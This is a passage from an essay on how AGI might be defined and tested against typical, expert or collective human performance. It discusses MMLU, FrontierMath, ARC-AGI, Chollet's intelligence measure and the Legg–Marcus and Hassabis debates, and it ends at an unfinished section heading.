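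How much training to allow is a difficult question. A commenter on Lenthall-Cleary's post suggests comparing the machine with the median human after one month of training, because most people do not know the rules of chess but an AGI should surely be able to play at a beginner's level. Lenthall-Cleary prefers to give both the machine and the human "appropriate training", because no new machine could already know an organisation's classified procedures. This allows for jobs that take longer to learn, but it makes the standard vague. Appropriate training for a surgeon lasts many years, and a median person who had completed it would no longer be typical.

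People can easily underestimate how far the best person is from the typical one. Many human traits roughly follow a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which most people are near the mean, and the standard deviation measures how widely they spread around it. About one person in a thousand is more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, one in a million is more than 4.8 above it, and the best of 8 billion is about 6.3 above it. On an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best person would score about 195, far above what IQ tests can measure. These figures are rough, because real traits may not follow the curve so far from the mean.

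Nobody is the best at everything. Suppose that ability in mathematics and ability in writing have a correlation of 0.5, so that people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. We would then expect the world's best mathematician to be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in writing, which is excellent, but more than six million people would write better. A machine that has to match the best person at both tasks must therefore outdo the best mathematician at writing and the best writer at mathematics. Each further task adds another person to match, and after a few dozen tasks the machine needs a combination of abilities that no human has ever had.

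### An expert made of many experts

One such composite person already serves as the human benchmark for MMLU, the question set from Metaculus's strong question. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25%. People without special expertise, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%. If they guessed at random whenever they did not know, they knew about one answer in eight. Expert-level accuracy is about 89.8%.

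The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, and no expert actually achieved it. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on the accuracy of human candidates at the 95th percentile in the exams that supplied the questions. For the US medical licensing exam this was around 87%. Where they had no such information, they made an educated guess. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which reports results for DeepMind's Gopher model, explains that the estimate was made for each task and then averaged. The "expert" is therefore a top medical candidate in the medical questions, a top law candidate in the legal ones, and so on.

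A real expert would score far lower than the composite expert. A doctor who scored 87% in professional medicine and matched the Mechanical Turk workers in the other 56 subjects would average 35.4%. If her training also brought her to 87% in nine related subjects, such as anatomy and biology, her average would still be only 43.7%. The strong question requires 90%, slightly more than the estimate for the composite expert.

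The figure for ordinary people is less certain than its decimal place suggests. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports testing human participants on MMLU questions, which the researchers believed nobody had done before. That belief is hard to reconcile with the Mechanical Turk result. But the paper also describes typical, careful participants as doing poorly on their own, so there is little doubt that most people would score far below 90%.

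Humanity's Last Exam draws on many more specialists. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions. One question is about the tendons that a particular bone supports in a hummingbird, and another requires identifying closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew. An ornithologist who could answer the first probably couldn't answer the second. The experts wanted to find the limits of current AI, and very hard questions are a sensible way to do that. But requiring a high score for AGI would mean requiring one system to have the knowledge of hundreds of specialists.

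Combining people's results also raised the human score in a real competition. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes an event at MIT for about forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts. They formed eight teams and had four and a half hours, with internet access, to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics questions. The average team solved 19% of the problems and the best team 26%, but 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading system on FrontierMath, solved 22%, which is above the human level if that means the average team's score but well below it if it means the combined score of all eight.

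Epoch AI considers the average a little too low, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields. It considers the combined score too high, because it gives the humans up to eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. It prefers a range of 20–30% for this competition. That range is based on highly selected mathematicians working in groups, and an ordinary adult would presumably have solved none of the problems.

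### What the Metaculus exams would ask of people

Anthony's proposed parity contest sets a lower bar than a composite expert would, since the machine only has to outscore two of three actual graduate students. The following scores are invented, for an exam with equal parts of physics, mathematics and computer science.

| Candidate | Physics | Mathematics | Computer science | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
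| Physics student | 90 | 40 | 40 | 56.7 |
| Mathematics student | 40 | 90 | 40 | 56.7 |
| Computer-science student | 40 | 40 | 90 | 56.7 |
| Machine | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ordinary adult | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The machine beats all three students overall, although it scores 30 points below the specialist in every field. If the interviewers ask only about physics, it can pass with an even lower score. The mathematics and computer-science students each score 40 in physics, so a machine with 45 beats two of the three students with half the physicist's mark. The ordinary adult fails both the test across all fields and the one on physics alone.

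The machine can pass either paper without matching a specialist in the specialist's own subject, so this exam is not superhuman. Most adults could not pass it because they lack the education it requires.

The exam would even fail many graduate students. Suppose a fourth student, exactly as able as the other three on the exam paper, takes the machine's place, so that only luck decides the order. The fourth student is equally likely to finish first, second, third or last, and passes only by finishing first or second. An exam that is supposed to detect parity with the students would therefore fail half of those who are equal to them.

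Metaculus's weak question is hard instead because the candidate must meet all four criteria. By definition, only about a quarter of SAT takers reach the 75th percentile in mathematics. Suppose, again for illustration, that 90% of all SAT takers could pass the pronoun test, 80% the Turing test and 60% the Atari game. If the four results are independent, 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 10.8%, would pass everything.

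Without independence, the share can be anywhere from 0 to 25%. It cannot exceed 25% because only 25% of candidates pass the mathematics. It could be zero because the failure rates on the four criteria are 75%, 10%, 20% and 40%, which add up to 145%, so every candidate could fail at least one. People who are good at mathematics are probably better than average at the other tasks too, so the true share would probably lie between 10.8% and 25%. Among all adults it would probably be lower, since many of them never prepared for a college-admission exam.

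A designer who wants half of all people to pass four independent tasks has to choose tasks that about 84% of people can do. With ten tasks the figure rises to 93%, and with a hundred to 99.3%. A long exam for ordinary people therefore has to consist almost entirely of tasks that nearly everyone can do, unless it allows some mistakes.

### Setting a bar that most adults clear

Lowering the pass mark of an existing exam so that ordinary people pass can also let narrow programs pass, as MMLU shows. Unspecialised people scored 34.5% on it. If that had been the pass mark, GPT-3 would have passed in 2020 with 43.9%, although Hendrycks and colleagues found that it was close to guessing in several subjects. UnifiedQA, a much smaller program trained to answer questions, would have passed with 48.9%, although it was narrow by any reasonable standard. The exam covers only academic and professional knowledge,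 in which ordinary people are weak, and leaves out most of what they are good at.

A better approach is to choose tasks that ordinary people can do. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg describes a "minimal AGI" as a machine that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. A lower bar would admit machines that fail at things anyone would expect of a person, while many people would fail to meet a much higher one.

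Lenthall-Cleary divides the same territory differently, partly to give names to levels that come before Legg's.

| What the system can do | Lenthall-Cleary's term | Legg's term |
|---|---|---|
| Solve unfamiliar problems well within the human range, even if below average | Baby AGI | None |
| Reason at a human level, perhaps without long-term memory, perception or continued learning | Weak AGI | None |
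| Do what a typical person can do (for Lenthall-Cleary, everything the average person can do on a computer) | Strong AGI | Minimal AGI |
| Match the best people | Weak ASI | Full AGI |
| Go far beyond the best people | Strong ASI | ASI |

Legg would call a system that matched the best people an AGI, while Lenthall-Cleary would call it a kind of superintelligence, even if they agreed completely about its abilities. The choice of level also changes the expected arrival date of AGI by years. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it.

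Lenthall-Cleary, who wrote in 2025 that baby AGI clearly existed and weak AGI was almost here, names these lower levels for a practical reason: people who keep saying "it's not AGI" may overlook how fast the systems are improving. This is a good reason to name an early milestone, though an alarming label can mislead people as much as a reassuring one. The warning also does not help to decide whether a particular machine has reached the milestone.

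In an interview with Google DeepMind, Legg proposes a test that would begin with a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which he knew how well people typically do. A machine that failed any of them would fail the test. If it passed them all, a team would spend a month or two looking for another cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine cannot. The team could examine the system's internals as well as its answers. If they found nothing after a few months, Legg would accept that for most practical purposes the machine was an AGI.

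Legg's test is much harder for a narrow system to pass than any of the exams above, because the examiners can probe wherever they suspect a weakness. The parity interviewers may also choose questions to favour the humans, but they have only two hours and can favour only three humans, all of them unusual. Legg's examiners have to stick to what people typically do, so a machine cannot fail for not knowing graduate physics.

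His rule that a single failure is enough is still too strict, for the same reason that the four criteria of the weak question are. Suppose that 99% of adults can do each of 1,000 tasks. If their failures are independent, only about one adult in 23,000 can do all of them. Abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but plenty of competent adults cannot read a map or recognise a face they have seen before. A team that spent two months looking for such a gap would find one in almost anybody.

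So the standard can become superhuman again even when every task in it is ordinary. The remedy is to count how many tasks a typical adult fails and allow the machine about as many failures. The kinds of tasks it fails also matter, because a machine that failed only at remembering things could stay within this limit and still be unable to hold down a job.

Memory is also the main worry about a low bar. Lenthall-Cleary's weak AGI may forget everything between conversations, like the GPT-4 that Matuschak called amnesiac. Such a system lacks something that the typical person relies on every day. There is still a case for counting it, because a person with severe amnesia can reason and converse, and few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence. But he is an exception and needs help that most adults do not.

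Legg gives the example of a new employee, who does not have to know everything on the first day but has to keep learning. In December 2025, he listed continual learning as one of the things AI systems did badly, along with some kinds of visual reasoning. He had earlier explained the problem to Patel by comparing models with the brain. A language model can use whatever is in its context window, the text in front of it, and it learns slowly from huge amounts of data during training. It has nothing in between like episodic memory, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day. Legg expected that adding this would require a change in the models' design.

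A bar at the level of ordinary people therefore excludes a system without memory, if the test includes the ordinary tasks that require memory. The objection counts against Lenthall-Cleary's weak AGI and against short exams, but not against strong AGI or Legg's minimal AGI. A machine that can beat a typical adult at law and medicine may still lack that adult's memory, which is unremarkable by human standards.

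The same comparison helps us judge other defects. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the leading models had already achieved generality, even though they invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They thought that fixing every flaw, including those common in people, would mean building a superintelligence. They are right that a machine should not have to be free of faults that most people share, but Legg's minimal bar does rule out faults that would surprise us in a person. A machine could meet it while being bad at arithmetic, but not if it forgot a colleague every morning.

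Legg also accepts that a machine at this level might not transform the world, since the typical person will not invent the successor to quantum theory. One of Lenthall-Cleary's readers goes further and says that a definition of AGI is no good if it includes most people, because most people cannot do the things that made AGI seem important.

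## The view that AGI should match the best people, or people taken together

Demis Hassabis also sets the bar above what most people can do. In an interview with CMSWire, he defined AGI as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can, "and I mean all". He included the highest levels of creativity, which people admire in great scientists and artists. Under this definition, a system would have to come up with a breakthrough mathematical conjecture of its own, not only prove an existing one.

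His reason is that the human brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible, so it is the only example we can compare a machine with. Human brains discovered relativity, and a machine that could do everything except that would still lack something that brains have.

Hassabis also has a commercial worry. The interviewer told him that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, considers AGI under-defined and wishes everyone could agree that it has already been passed and move on to superintelligence. Hassabis replied that AGI should not become a marketing term. A high bar does make it harder for a company to claim too early that it has built AGI. A precise bar would too, but "all" is too vague for an examiner to know which abilities to test or how many failures to allow.

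### The Einstein test

Hassabis proposed a more definite test in February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), developers would train a system on all human information up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him as saying that a system that did so would be an AGI. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* quotes him earlier wondering whether a system could invent Go, rather than just play it, or discover relativity with the information Einstein had.

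程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version of the test in which the training data stops at 1901 and the system is asked for Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity and the photoelectric effect. The choice of year matters because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would already have the starting point of general relativity. With the 1901 cut-off, it would have to find its own starting point, but it would also lack Philipp Lenard's 1902 measurements of the photoelectric effect, which Einstein used.

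This head start could spoil the test if finding the starting point is the hard part. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) borrows Einstein's description of discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks language models can increasingly do the deduction but have no mechanism for the jump. The Decoder reports that he concedes a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. He also accepts that models can pick the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. But he thinks they cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

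There is a case for choosing relativity over another difficult problem. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) roughly divides discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. It lists AI discoveries in the first two categories, such as protein structures and a formula for dark matter, but has only a question mark in the third, where general relativity belongs.

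Nobody can run the test on an ordinary commercial model, because it has read about relativity. Disguising the question doesn't help. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which an OpenAI model had to say which of two rival theories was a reinterpretation. Einstein's theory, for example, reinterpreted the equations that Hendrik Lorentz had explained with an aether. The model was right in 87% of trials with the real names and in 48%, no better than guessing, when the researchers renamed everything. Even with the names changed, though, it got relativity right all twelve times, because one of the theory's formulas is recognisable from its algebra alone.

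The developers would therefore have to train a new model on old text, and there isn't much of it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, collected 54 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) from before their cut-off, while Meta used about 15 trillion to train Llama 3.1. The old corpus is also in English, although Einstein and many of the physicists he argued with published in German, and only 0.13% of it is Royal Society papers. The model trained on it answered 43% of an easy set of school science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. On a harder set it scored 28%, when guessing would give about 25%.

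Some of those questions are unfair to a model trained only on text up to 1913, because they require later knowledge. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) compared a larger model, trained on text from before 1931, with a matching model trained on modern text. Removing the anachronistic questions closed only about half the gap between them. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to poor scans. In their experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

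Modern facts also get in through misdated documents and editors' footnotes. Despite a filter, the model's training left it with information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. One footnote about curved space could ruin an Einstein test. Developers can also introduce modern material when they teach the model to answer questions, because they usually use modern examples. Levine and colleagues started with etiquette manuals and cookbooks but then used a current model to judge the answers, and an early version of their model answered in lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter and limited the sample answers almost entirely to words in the historical passages.

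Even with a clean model, the examiners would have to pose the problem without hinting at the solution. Asking it to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit would itself be a hint, because physicists in 1911 had many unsolved problems and did not know which mattered. They would also have to supply the results of any experiment the system requested, if people could have carried it out at the time.

A machine should also get many runs at the test, because Hassabis takes the best result from the whole population to show what brains can do. About 1.75 billion people were alive in 1911, and one of them found general relativity, though the mathematician David Hilbert came close in the same weeks of 1915 after hearing Einstein lecture. A machine as able as a randomly chosen person of 1911 would almost certainly fail a single run.

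We would learn very little if one of today's historical models failed, since they can barely do school science. A pass would be impressive but would not prove that the system was general. Einstein needed his friend Marcel Grossmann to introduce him to the geometry he used, and a model that had read both the mathematics and the physics might connect them more easily than he did. The model might also be hopeless at everything else. Hassabis complains that current systems are inconsistent, so his definition requires more than his test does.

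### Systems that would change the world

Lenthall-Cleary's reader, who rejects any definition of AGI that most people would meet, was thinking of the writing on AI risk. In that literature, AGI meant a machine that could drive science and technology, as only a small minority of people do. People who have read for years that AGI might kill everyone will assume that anything called AGI has the dangerous properties they read about. On this view, calling a machine with the abilities of an average adult "AGI" is misleading, whatever "general" literally means.

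Lenthall-Cleary answered that these warnings are mostly about superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject is called *Superintelligence*, and in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, superintelligence rather than AGI causes human extinction. Lenthall-Cleary also saw little reason to preserve a muddled usage when writers can easily explain what they mean.

The word's history is more mixed than that answer suggests. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of AGI, titled an essay about it *AGI Ruin*, and he had in mind systems far more capable than an average adult. So the reader is right that many people learned the word in this sense. But many others learned it from companies or newspapers, and a warning that relies on everyone sharing an unstated definition could be misunderstood. A writer can avoid this by specifying, for example, that they mean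 a system that can do original research.

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, also defines AGI by a consequential ability, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter doesn't explain this wording, but its other commitments suggest a reason. OpenAI promised to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building it first. Promises like these need a threshold tied to the technology's effects. A system that did most paid work better than people would transform the economy whether or not anyone thought it was really intelligent.

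The Charter's bar is lower than Hassabis's because a system can meet it while failing at a large minority of work. In law, for example, the system presumably has to outperform practising lawyers rather than the best lawyer alive. The bar is still far beyond any individual. Like Nilsson's employment test, the Charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so a collection of specialised programs might qualify.

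The bar can also move, because when machines do a job cheaply, its price falls, and the jobs that people still do better make up a larger share of valuable work. Machines could take over most of the work that was valuable in 2018 without ever outperforming people at most of the work that is valuable by then.

### Humanity taken together

Definitions of AGI that mention "humans" without saying which ones may refer to the species as a whole. People say that humans have walked on the moon, although only twelve have, and humans can discover relativity in the same sense. On this reading, "general" describes the range of what people can do between them. A test of AGI can then be one that nearly everyone would fail, because no individual has to be able to pass it.

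If generality belongs to humanity as a whole, it is odd to demand it of a single machine. It would be fairer to compare humanity with a very large number of copies of the machine, perhaps trained differently, working together. Like people, they might invent things as a group that none could invent alone.

Someone could instead attribute the range to the kind of brain that people have. Almost any healthy child could grow up to be a farmer or an accountant, and nobody has to be both. This fits Hassabis's argument well because it explains why people who discover nothing are still generally intelligent. For machines, however, the counterpart to a kind of brain is a kind of design, and DeepMind has used one kind, neural networks, both to win at Go and to predict protein structures. A design could count as general because developers could train a separate program for every human job, even if no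 program could do a second one. A test of AGI would then admit the narrow systems it should keep out.

### The argument between Legg and Marcus

In 2023, Shane Legg wrote on Twitter that AGI was not far off. He used a lower bar, defining AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He added that some people now wanted to set the bar "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it", and he took this as a sign of how much progress there had been.

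Marcus replied that Legg was the one moving the bar, and compared this to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. About eighteen months earlier, Marcus had proposed a definition that required resourcefulness and reliability comparable to, or beyond, human intelligence. He had also offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks, two of which ordinary untrained people could not do. He says the field generally found these criteria reasonable at the time.

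Marcus also argued that the average person is the wrong standard for a machine. People are bad at long multiplication, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than people at it. In the same way, he thinks an AGI should do what people ask when it can, and recognize and decline the requests it can't carry out.

This is a good argument about what customers should expect, but a weaker one about general intelligence. A calculator is reliable partly because it does so little, and no person is that reliable at everything. Marcus also didn't need such a high standard to dispute Legg's forecast. His examples of what machines could not yet do included coping with unusual situations on the road, answering questions about a new film and learning the rules of a game from brief instructions. Typical people can do all of these, so if he was right, the machines of 2023 also failed Legg's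 test.

Legg's remark about raised bars is unfair to Marcus in particular, since some of his tasks were already beyond ordinary people in 2022. But his earlier definition refers to "human intelligence" without specifying whose, as such definitions usually do. This vagueness may be why it caused so little argument then.

Legg later gave the two standards separate names, minimal AGI and full AGI. According to The Decoder, full AGI includes exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Using separate names settles most of the dispute over what "AGI" means, though Marcus can still call minimal AGI a poor goal and Legg can still call it a milestone.

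### How long the gap between the bars might last

If a system passed the high bar soon after the low one, the choice between them would matter much less. Some people expect this because AI abilities are so uneven. They think that by the time a system's weakest ability reaches human level, most of its other abilities will be far above it.

Suppose a system has 100 abilities, which vary around its average as widely as people vary around theirs. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the weakest ability will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the system's average. When the weakest reaches the typical person's level, the average ability will be better than that of about 99.4% of people. If the abilities vary twice as widely, the average one will be about 5 standard deviations above the typical person, a level that only a few people in ten million reach. So the first system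 with no ability below human level would probably be superhuman, or close to it, at most things.

A system that matches the typical person at everything may still take a long time to reach the high bar. To match the best person at everything, its weakest ability has to rise about 6.3 standard deviations, from the typical person's level to the best person's. If all its abilities improve at the same rate, a lead in the others does not shorten the time this takes. The system reaches the high bar soon only if its weak abilities improve quickly, or if the bar concerns a few abilities, such as scientific discovery, in which it is already strong.

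The history of individual skills is the most direct evidence, and it is mixed. In 1967 a chess program that could beat most adults was competing in amateur tournaments, but it took another thirty years for a program to beat the world champion. Progress on MMLU was much faster. GPT-3 already outscored ordinary people in 2020, and in March 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4, close to the estimate for the composite expert. Some of that gain may come from contamination, meaning test questions in the training data.

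It would be more useful to track the abilities current systems are worst at, such as remembering what happened last week, and to measure typical and exceptional people on the same tasks. If the systems improved steadily, we could use their rate of improvement to estimate the gap between matching typical people and matching exceptional ones. But if memory needs a new design, as Legg expects, it might hardly improve for years and then pass through the whole human range at once.

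Forecasts are weaker evidence. Legg's forecasts put full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In February 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in five to eight years, but Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis has shortened this to two or three. If Hassabis still means all human abilities, he expects AI to meet the high bar at about the time Legg gives it even odds of meeting the low one. But he and Legg may have different standards in mind, since Kanchwala describes Hassabis's AGI as human-level cognition across "a broad range of abilities". A gap of three to six years is also long for a government that has to decide when a law takes effect.

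### Einstein's contemporaries and the line with superintelligence

Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911 and did not discover general relativity. If general intelligence required passing the Einstein test, she would have lacked it, as would almost everyone else alive at the time. Hassabis could reply that Curie didn't need to be tested because she had a human brain, whereas a machine's general intelligence has to be demonstrated. That is a sensible way to treat an unfamiliar machine. But it makes the Einstein test a demanding form of evidence for general intelligence rather than part of its definition, so a machine that failed might still be as generally intelligent as Curie.

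Einstein himself would not meet most versions of the high bar. The answers below are judgements about what each standard implies.

| Standard | Compares the machine with | Would Einstein have met it? | Room left below superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein test | One physicist's greatest discovery | Yes | A lot, because the system may be poor at other things |
| Ability to drive science and technology | Successful researchers | Yes | Some |
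| OpenAI's Charter | The people who do each kind of work | No | Some, because it covers only most paid work |
| All human abilities at their highest level | The best person at each task | No | Almost none |
| Humanity working together | Billions of people | No | None, because the system would already be past it |

Under the fourth standard, a system could even become a superintelligence before it became an AGI, reversing the usual order. A superintelligence only has to outperform everyone at nearly all tasks, while an AGI in Hassabis's sense has to show every human ability. A system that surpassed everyone at 99 tasks out of 100 but could not do the last would be a superintelligence but not yet an AGI. Legg's higher threshold for superintelligence avoids some of this problem, but he would then have to say how far beyond the best people it lies.

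## The view that a test should measure learning rather than knowledge

The standards described so far compare a machine's abilities with people's, and differ mainly in which people they use for the comparison. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that no such comparison can establish general intelligence, however high the bar is set, because it ignores how the machine acquired its skill.

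### Why skill alone proves little

Chollet thinks we are right to take good chess as a sign of intelligence in a person, because anyone who plays well must have learned to, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers may have written their own knowledge of the game into the program, or trained it on so many games that it seldom meets an unfamiliar position. Chollet calls this "buying" skill with prior knowledge or data.

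He illustrates the point with a program that stores situations together with good responses to them. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and gives the same response. Given unlimited examples, even this program could master any video game. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, needed the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. OpenAI Five could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

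Chollet therefore rejects the complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine masters something. In his view, the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its engineers, who could have solved many other problems. He concludes that only skill at learning a wide range of unfamiliar things can prove that a machine is intelligent. Replacing chess with graduate physics as the test does not help, because developers can also produce skill at physics through built-in knowledge or enough training data.

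Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, similarly sees general intelligence as less about already knowing how to do things than about being able to figure out things you don't know how to do. By this standard, a machine that has never read a law book may fail a law exam and still be an AGI, if it could teach itself law. But the standard sets no limit on how much practice the machine may need. A system that took 45,000 years to learn each new game could still meet it, whereas Chollet wants to count that time against the system.

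### Chollet's measure

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × *G* ÷ (*P* + *E*)]

Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. The other three quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Chollet expresses each one as a share of the length of the solution, meaning the shortest program that does the task well enough.

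- Priors (*P*) are the share of the solution that the system already has when it starts.
- Experience (*E*) is the share that it receives during practice. Only information that is relevant and new to the system counts. A fast learner therefore pays nothing for lessons that repeat what it has understood, while a slow learner that needs the repetition does pay.
- Generalisation difficulty (*G*) is the share still missing for someone who has both the system as it was at the start and the shortest program that gets every practice example right. If it is zero, nothing in the test is really new.

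Suppose that two systems end up equally good at the same task. The first starts with 10% of the solution and gets 30% from practice, and *G* is 60%, so it scores 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The developers of the second built in 60% of the solution. It also gets 30% from practice, but *G* is only 10%, so it scores 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. An exam would give both the same mark, while Chollet's measure makes the first more than 13 times as intelligent. (His full formula also averages over the different ways that practice could go, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores less.)

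Someone still has to choose the tasks. Chollet chooses those that matter to people, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. He therefore disagrees with the universal definition of intelligence that Legg once worked on, and measures machines against people.

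Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. He offers it as a guide to designing tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, expresses doubt that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, while accepting that efficient learning is a sign of it. The doubt seems reasonable. A surgeon near retirement may learn new procedures more slowly than a student would, but a hospital would still rather have her operate. If an AGI has the general competence of a human being, it needs knowledge, because an efficient learner that hasn't learned anything yet is not competent.

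### Puzzles with coloured grids

Chollet's practical substitute for the formula is a collection of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. He tried to make the priors similar for people and machines by using only ideas that some psychologists think people are born with: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and basic counting and geometry. The puzzles contain no words and no pictures of real things. He limited experience by giving only about three examples of each rule. To keep the puzzles unfamiliar, he made every one different and kept some secret.

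Each example is a pair of grids, before and after. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, with every square right. In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a simplified version in a single row, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty squares.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | `R . . . B` | `. . . R B` |
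| Second example | `B . . . . . R` | `B R . . . . .` |

In the first example, red moves three squares to the right. That could be the whole rule, but in the second example red moves five squares to the left. Both examples fit the rule that red moves towards blue and stops when it gets there. In the test grid, blue is at the top of a column and red is at the bottom. Neither example includes vertical movement, but most people would put red directly under blue without hesitation. A program that had learned only to slide red along its row would get both examples right and fail the test. Chollet calls this gap between the examples and the test generalisation difficulty.

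At first there was little evidence of how well ordinary people would do. Two people had scored 97% and 98% on the secret puzzles, and each puzzle in the collection had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs. Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the puzzles, and in March 2025 it released a harder collection, ARC-AGI-2. Many of the new puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, resize some coloured shapes and fit them into matching holes.

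This time the foundation tested 407 members of the public, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI-2*. For each puzzle in the final collection, at least two people found the solution, which is what the foundation means when it says that people can solve 100% of them. But people succeeded in only 62% of their attempts at all the candidate puzzles, and in 66% of their attempts at those that Chollet and colleagues kept. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background made no clear difference, so the puzzles apparently don't favour graduates. This is encouraging for anyone who wants the standard to be a typical human.

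Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault call this way of reporting human results deceptive in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*. Participants earned $5 for each puzzle they solved and lost nothing by skipping, so they had a reason to avoid puzzles that looked hard, which would make the average too high. But Chollet and colleagues counted any look longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who moved on after six seconds had failed the puzzle, which would make the average too low. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Either way, nearly everyone would fail if the pass mark were 100%, and about 60% is a better guess at what a typical person can do.

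### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

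The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring, which uses the number of actions as a proxy for experience and does not penalize thinking between them. For each level, the examiners divide a human baseline by the machine's number of actions and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 50 gets 4%. To save money, the examiners stop a run at five times the human number. They also give later levels more weight, so in a game with five levels, the first counts for only a fifteenth of the total. A machine that completed the first level of every such game as efficiently as people, but completed no others, would score 6.7%.

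At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten people who tried the game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April the foundation was using roughly the median of the people who finished the level, which is closer to a typical person but still leaves out everyone who gave up.

The foundation again says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this is again true only of the group. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to finish it. A game that only 30% of people could finish would still pass this check about 85% of the time, though six or more people did finish many of the games. The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, writes that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average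 tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure. Still, the scoring makes a result well below 100% likely, because an unfinished level earns nothing and about half of those who finish a level take at least as many actions as the baseline.

### The scores since 2020

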